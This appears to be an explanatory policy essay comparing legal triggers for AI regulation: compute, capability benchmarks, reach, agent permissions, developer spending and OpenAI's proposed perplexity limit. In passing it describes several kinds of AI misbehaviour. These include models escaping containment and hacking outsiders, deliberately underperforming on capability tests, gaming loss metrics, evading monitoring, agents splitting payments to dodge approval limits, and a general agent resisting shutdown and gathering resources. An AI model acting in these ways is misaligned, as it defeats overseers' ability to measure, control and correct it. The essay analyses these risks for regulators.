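The AI Act misses unreleased models because its scope is deliberately limited. It is built on product-safety law, which doesn't regulate manufacturers until they supply a product. That limit suits products like toasters, whose prototypes rarely harm anyone outside the workshop, but an AI model can harm outsiders while it is still being tested.

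Rules triggered by release can also catch people by mistake. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models or code alongside their papers may become liable under the Act, because its drafters did not account for this practice. A doctoral student who shares a small model so others can check her results could then have more duties than a company that does not release a far stronger one.

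### Who pays if an unreleased model causes harm?

Other laws only partly fill the gap. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to Soares that under the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. That defence fits an escaped model well. In California, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI calls the case completely without merit, and hacking laws usually require that a person intended the breach.

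The European Commission proposed, then withdrew, a separate directive that would have helped victims prove claims about AI, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents during testing have since revived calls for a replacement. Until there is one, a European company hacked by an escaped model will mostly depend on national negligence law. It will have to show what the developer should have done to contain the model, and most of the evidence will be on the developer's servers.

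## Would other legal triggers work better?

Several other triggers would track particular harms better than training compute does, but none could replace it for every purpose. Compute is also becoming less reliable for its main purpose, identifying the most advanced models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Many of them may therefore not count as frontier models under California law.

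Lawmakers can compare alternative triggers by asking whether each one corresponds to the harm, whether officials can measure it before the harm occurs, how a company could game it, and who bears the consequences of a mistake.

| Trigger | Tracks the harm? | Measurable beforehand? | How a company could game it | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Poorly | Yes | Use another technique | Makers of harmless systems |
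| Application | Well, for known uses | Usually | Describe the product differently | People affected by unlisted uses |
| Tested capability | Well, if the test matches the danger | Only once a model exists | Score badly on purpose | The public, if a test misses a skill |
| Reach | Well, for harms that grow with use | Only as users arrive | Undercount users | Early users |
| Permissions and tools | Well, for harmful actions by agents | Yes, if records are accurate | Split one large action into small ones | Outsiders, if a record is wrong |
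| Developer | Well, for security and internal use | Yes, from accounts | Move work to another company | The public, if a small developer is dangerous |
| Perplexity | Loosely | Yes, during training | Worsen the score without weakening the model | Developers that comply |

### Naming the risk instead of AI

Schuett argues that lawmakers should drop the term "artificial intelligence" and define the main sources of each risk instead. These could be techniques such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physically interacting with the environment. For example, a law on warehouse accidents could cover machines that move heavy objects near people, whether or not they count as AI.

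Applications are the best trigger of the three for harms that come from a known use. A police force knows it is buying facial recognition before it scans anyone's face, and the people at risk are the ones it will scan. But the provider of a general model may not know what customers will do with it.

Training techniques make the worst legal triggers. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train chatbots as well as robots, so a rule triggered by its use would treat a poetry assistant and a hacking agent alike. A developer could also avoid the rule by getting the same result with a different technique. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with genetically modified crops. EU law targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers used chemicals or radiation to cause random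 mutations instead. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the law targeted.

Capabilities lie closer to the danger, but a law that names "skill at cyberattacks" still needs a test for it.

### Testing capability directly

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed such a test for the Joint Research Centre. It would help officials to decide which models have the "high-impact capabilities" that place them in the EU AI Act's strictest class. The three researchers propose a basket of six benchmarks and work through an example with four:

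- MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge with ten possible answers to each question
- GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks

They use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varies most between models, and they interpret this combination as general capability. Each test has its own weight. The table shows these weights applied to an imaginary model's scores, which are written as fractions of 1.

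| Test | Weight | Model's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.52 | 1.70 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.80 | 1.58 |

The last column adds up to 6.48. Subtracting a constant, 5.25, leaves a score of 1.23.

Officials would choose a reference model, and its score would be the cut-off. The study uses GPT-4o as an example, which sets the cut-off at 0.99, so the imaginary model would count as having high-impact capabilities.

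To save money, providers would test a model in three steps:

1. They run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% needs no further tests.
2. They run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. They run the remaining tests, including two in which the model works as an agent on programming and machine-learning tasks, and calculate the total.

The percentages are only illustrative. As a rough guide, a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. Mistakenly testing a harmless model would therefore take little of its developer's money or time.

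This procedure fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares models with the most advanced ones, but it doesn't measure any particular danger. The researchers deliberately chose tests of general ability, so a model with exceptional skill in virology but a score of 60% on MMLU-Pro would be excluded at the first step. The method would probably identify the most advanced models more accurately than compute does, but it would also miss specialised ones.

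A trigger for a specific danger needs a more specific test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons in which novices attempt simulated versions of an attack's main steps, some with a model's help and some without. If 10% succeeded alone and 30% succeeded with the model, the model would have tripled the success rate. This test comes much closer to measuring the harm than a general knowledge exam, but it takes more time and needs many volunteers.

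Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model can't score much above 93% without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of the maximum, and would review the whole basket every six months. They sensibly let officials set the maximum below 100%, since a test with that many errors would otherwise never qualify for retirement.

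Replacing tests is harder when models can do almost everything testers think of. A post on the forum LessWrong, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, points out that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk stays below some limit. A benchmark that every leading model passes cannot show this for any of them. The post suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved.

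A developer could also make its model score low on purpose. In the worked example, losing eight points on GPQA-diamond would reduce the total to 0.97, just below the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a low score would damage the developer's reputation with customers, that statistical checks or whistleblowers could expose the manipulation, and that a regulator's higher result should override the developer's. The reputation argument is reasonable for products but weak for a model the developer keeps for itself, since that model has no customers.

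Since nobody can test a model before it exists, direct testing works best after an earlier trigger has told officials where to look.

### Counting the people a model reaches

Another study for the Joint Research Centre, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, proposes that a model could pose a systemic risk because of how many people use it. CADE's summary of the study, *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Providers would report their user numbers every month. Those with only a few thousand users would be exempt, while a model with millions could face additional oversight.

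Reach tracks harms that grow with use. If a chatbot gives seriously wrong medical advice to one user in 10,000, it will mislead 10,000 people if it has 100 million users and five if it has 50,000. Its skill at mathematics hardly affects those numbers. Reach is a very poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, because one capable user may be enough to carry one out.

Most companies already track user numbers, but these leave out some of the people a model affects. A job applicant whom an AI hiring agent rejects never interacts with the model, so the count would not include her. A provider may also count a business customer as one user even if a million people use that customer's app. Nor can it easily count people who download a free model and run it on their own computers.

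Regulators can't use reach to detect a risk before a system has users. That is acceptable for harms that build up slowly, such as bias or misinformation, because officials can step in while the audience is growing. The study acknowledges that its approach would bring more providers under the Act and require regulators to develop expertise in social effects. If the threshold were too low, the extra providers would bear most of the cost.

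### Rules on permissions and tools

If an agent's power comes from its loop, tools and permissions, as Osmond and Jego argue, a legal duty could begin when an organisation connects a model to something important. An accounting agent that can pay suppliers without approval might need a spending limit, a log of its actions and a quick way to reverse them. The same model would need none of these if it could only read invoices.

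This trigger fits the harm well when the danger is an unauthorised or mistaken action. It also works before anything goes wrong, since an inspector can read an agent's settings on its first day. The organisation that wants the agent to have more power pays for the safeguards, which seems fair.

Permission rules are easy to get around if they are too simple. If any payment above €5,000 needs a person's approval, an agent could pay a €20,000 bill in five instalments of €4,000. The rule would also need a limit on the total.

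Records of an agent's access can also be wrong. In the tests where a configuration error connected Anthropic's models to the internet, Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. A permission rule should therefore depend on what an agent can actually reach, and inspectors should test this by trying to connect to outside systems from the agent's environment rather than relying on paperwork.

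Permission rules would not address the risk of text-only advice about weapons. They would also apply to every organisation that builds an agent, which could mean many thousands of inspections, whereas only a few companies develop the leading models.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

A law could instead impose duties on a company that cover all its advanced AI work. Bank regulators do something similar when they supervise a bank's overall finances as well as its individual products. An AI developer that spent more than, say, $1 billion a year on research might have to protect its models from theft, monitor the agents it uses internally and report any escape.

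A rule based on a company's spending would cover models the company never released, and it would cover Anthropic even if its next model needed little compute. It would suit harms that depend on how a company behaves, such as poor security or careless testing. Officials could check spending in the company's accounts before there was a model to examine.

Wang and colleagues explain why the companies that develop general-purpose models have so much influence, though they don't propose a trigger of this kind. These companies are few, other businesses depend on them for models and computing power, and they can still control the systems they release. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), training ever-larger models also made the industry easier to regulate, because officials could follow the scarce chips and energy it required. If better methods reduce the need for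 scale, a regulator may find it easier to watch a few companies than every large training run.

A threshold based on research spending would be better than one based on revenue, which would exempt a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell. A company could still stay under the threshold by dividing $1.2 billion of research among three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million, unless the law counted the whole group's spending. Moving the work to an independent partner would be harder to detect.

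The most serious error would be exempting small developers whose models are dangerous. A university with a dangerous biology model would fall far below any sensible spending threshold, and the public would bear the risk. You also can't tell from a company's size which of its models need testing. A large developer should not have to write a safety report on a program that sorts photographs.

### A limit measured by perplexity

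OpenAI has proposed a trigger that would do more than require tests or reports. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

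Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a three-word text and, just before seeing each word, gives it a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 respectively. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, their geometric mean. Perplexity is one divided by this mean, so here it is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

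Researchers usually report this number's logarithm, also called loss. OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

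The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a legal trigger. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the chips, its compute falls by 90% but its perplexity stays the same. The developer can also measure perplexity during pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, before the model has learned to work as an agent.

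Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

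OpenAI's record supports Kaplan. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the company's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all the progress of those years, when OpenAI introduced models that reason step by step. Pretraining started to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so a limit would slow the company down more today than in 2024.

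Kaplan also objects that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. As an extreme example, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it gives every word with a Z a probability of zero. One such word in the test makes the product of the probabilities zero, and dividing by zero makes the perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from honest changes in method. Even when developers are honest, their scores are difficult to compare because companies divide text into tokens in different ways.

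Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The limit could then increase the risk of the harm it was meant to prevent.

These objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan would also measure the model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. These additions would bring back the difficulties of capability testing, but a developer would find it much harder to game four measures at once than one.

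Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its faults, if a reasonable third party enforces it. They warn that companies could keep discovering better methods without using them, and that progress would then jump if someone broke the agreement or stole the methods. They still think the time gained would be worth having. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, so their proposed agreement is not yet a workable rule.

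A perplexity limit would also apply equally to an isolated model and to one with wide access to other systems. Andrew O'Shei (2026) makes this point in a personal blog post, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, which argues that perplexity can't show what an agent will do "when handed an API key" (a code that lets a program use an online service).

### The case for broad definitions

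Bundled definitions, which combine several properties, have advantages that critics sometimes underrate. A broad definition can give companies certainty, because a company that is plainly covered doesn't have to pay for tests and legal advice to find out whether the law applies to it. Legislators can also pass a broad definition quickly, without waiting for an agreed scale for autonomy or deception. No such scale exists, and a government that waited for one might not act until after the first disaster. Breadth also makes the law harder to evade. If the EU's law on crops had covered every deliberate genetic change, seed producers could not have avoided it by using radiation.

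The best argument for a legal trigger that combines capability, autonomy and generality is that some dangers arise only when a system has all three. A capable, autonomous program that can only play Go will not resist being switched off. A capable, general model without autonomy acts only when instructed, and an autonomous, general agent with little skill soon gets stuck. A system strong in all three could pursue a goal for weeks, find ways around unexpected obstacles and obtain the money or computing power it needed.

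Separate rules can miss such a system. Suppose inspectors score capability, autonomy and generality from 0 to 10, and each property has its own rule with a cut-off of 8.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Generality | Covered by separate rules? | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-round agent | 7 | 7 | 7 | No | 343 |
| Go program | 9 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 18 |
| Text-only model that can help make a virus | 9 | 1 | 8 | Yes | 72 |

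The separate rules cover the harmless Go program but not the agent. A rule that multiplied the scores and set a cut-off of 100 would correct both errors, but it would not cover the text-only model, which is dangerous even without autonomy. A combined definition therefore works for loss of control but not for weapons.

A single combined score also doesn't show whether an agent is dangerous because of its permissions or its skills, so a developer can't use it to decide what to fix. The developer can remove some permissions in an afternoon, but may have to retrain the model to remove a dangerous skill.

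Broad definitions are therefore easier to defend in a law that only asks companies to register than in a criminal ban.

### Separate triggers in layers

The alternative is to give each duty a trigger that suits it. Large developers would have duties on security and internal use. Models would be chosen for testing based on their compute or perplexity, and the safeguards they needed would depend on the results of tests for specific dangers. An agent with broader permissions would need closer human oversight. Fairness rules would apply to it depending on what it was used for, and its provider would have to monitor its effects on society if it reached enough people.

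A company would then face only the duties that fit its product. A small firm that sold a hiring agent would have to check it for bias and limit what it could do unsupervised, but would not have to assess whether the underlying model could help make a virus. The model's developer would make that assessment once for all its customers.

Adding layers also creates problems. Each new threshold is another line to argue about, and companies can keep a system just below several of them at once, as with the all-round agent. An official therefore needs the power to consider a system as a whole. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for providers to consider capabilities, propensities and affordances together, and the Commission can designate a model after weighing several criteria. This discretion makes the law less predictable, but it would affect only a few unusual systems.

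Wang and colleagues doubt that lawmakers should have a separate layer of rules for general-purpose models. One model can write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, which raise concerns about suitable content, confidentiality and security respectively. These uses share only the model's technical features, such as its size and compute, so a rule for the model covers many uses but addresses none of them in depth. Wang and colleagues would mainly regulate uses and their consequences.

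They do allow technical triggers as a last resort when three conditions hold: rules about uses are impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

Help with biological weapons probably meets these conditions, because regulators could enforce a rule about use only after an attack, and a developer can test for the skill before release. An agent that breaks out of its developer's computers meets them too, since nobody is using it at that point. Unfair hiring doesn't meet the first condition, because a regulator can compare how an employer treats different groups of applicants without knowing how much compute the model took to train or how well it predicts text.
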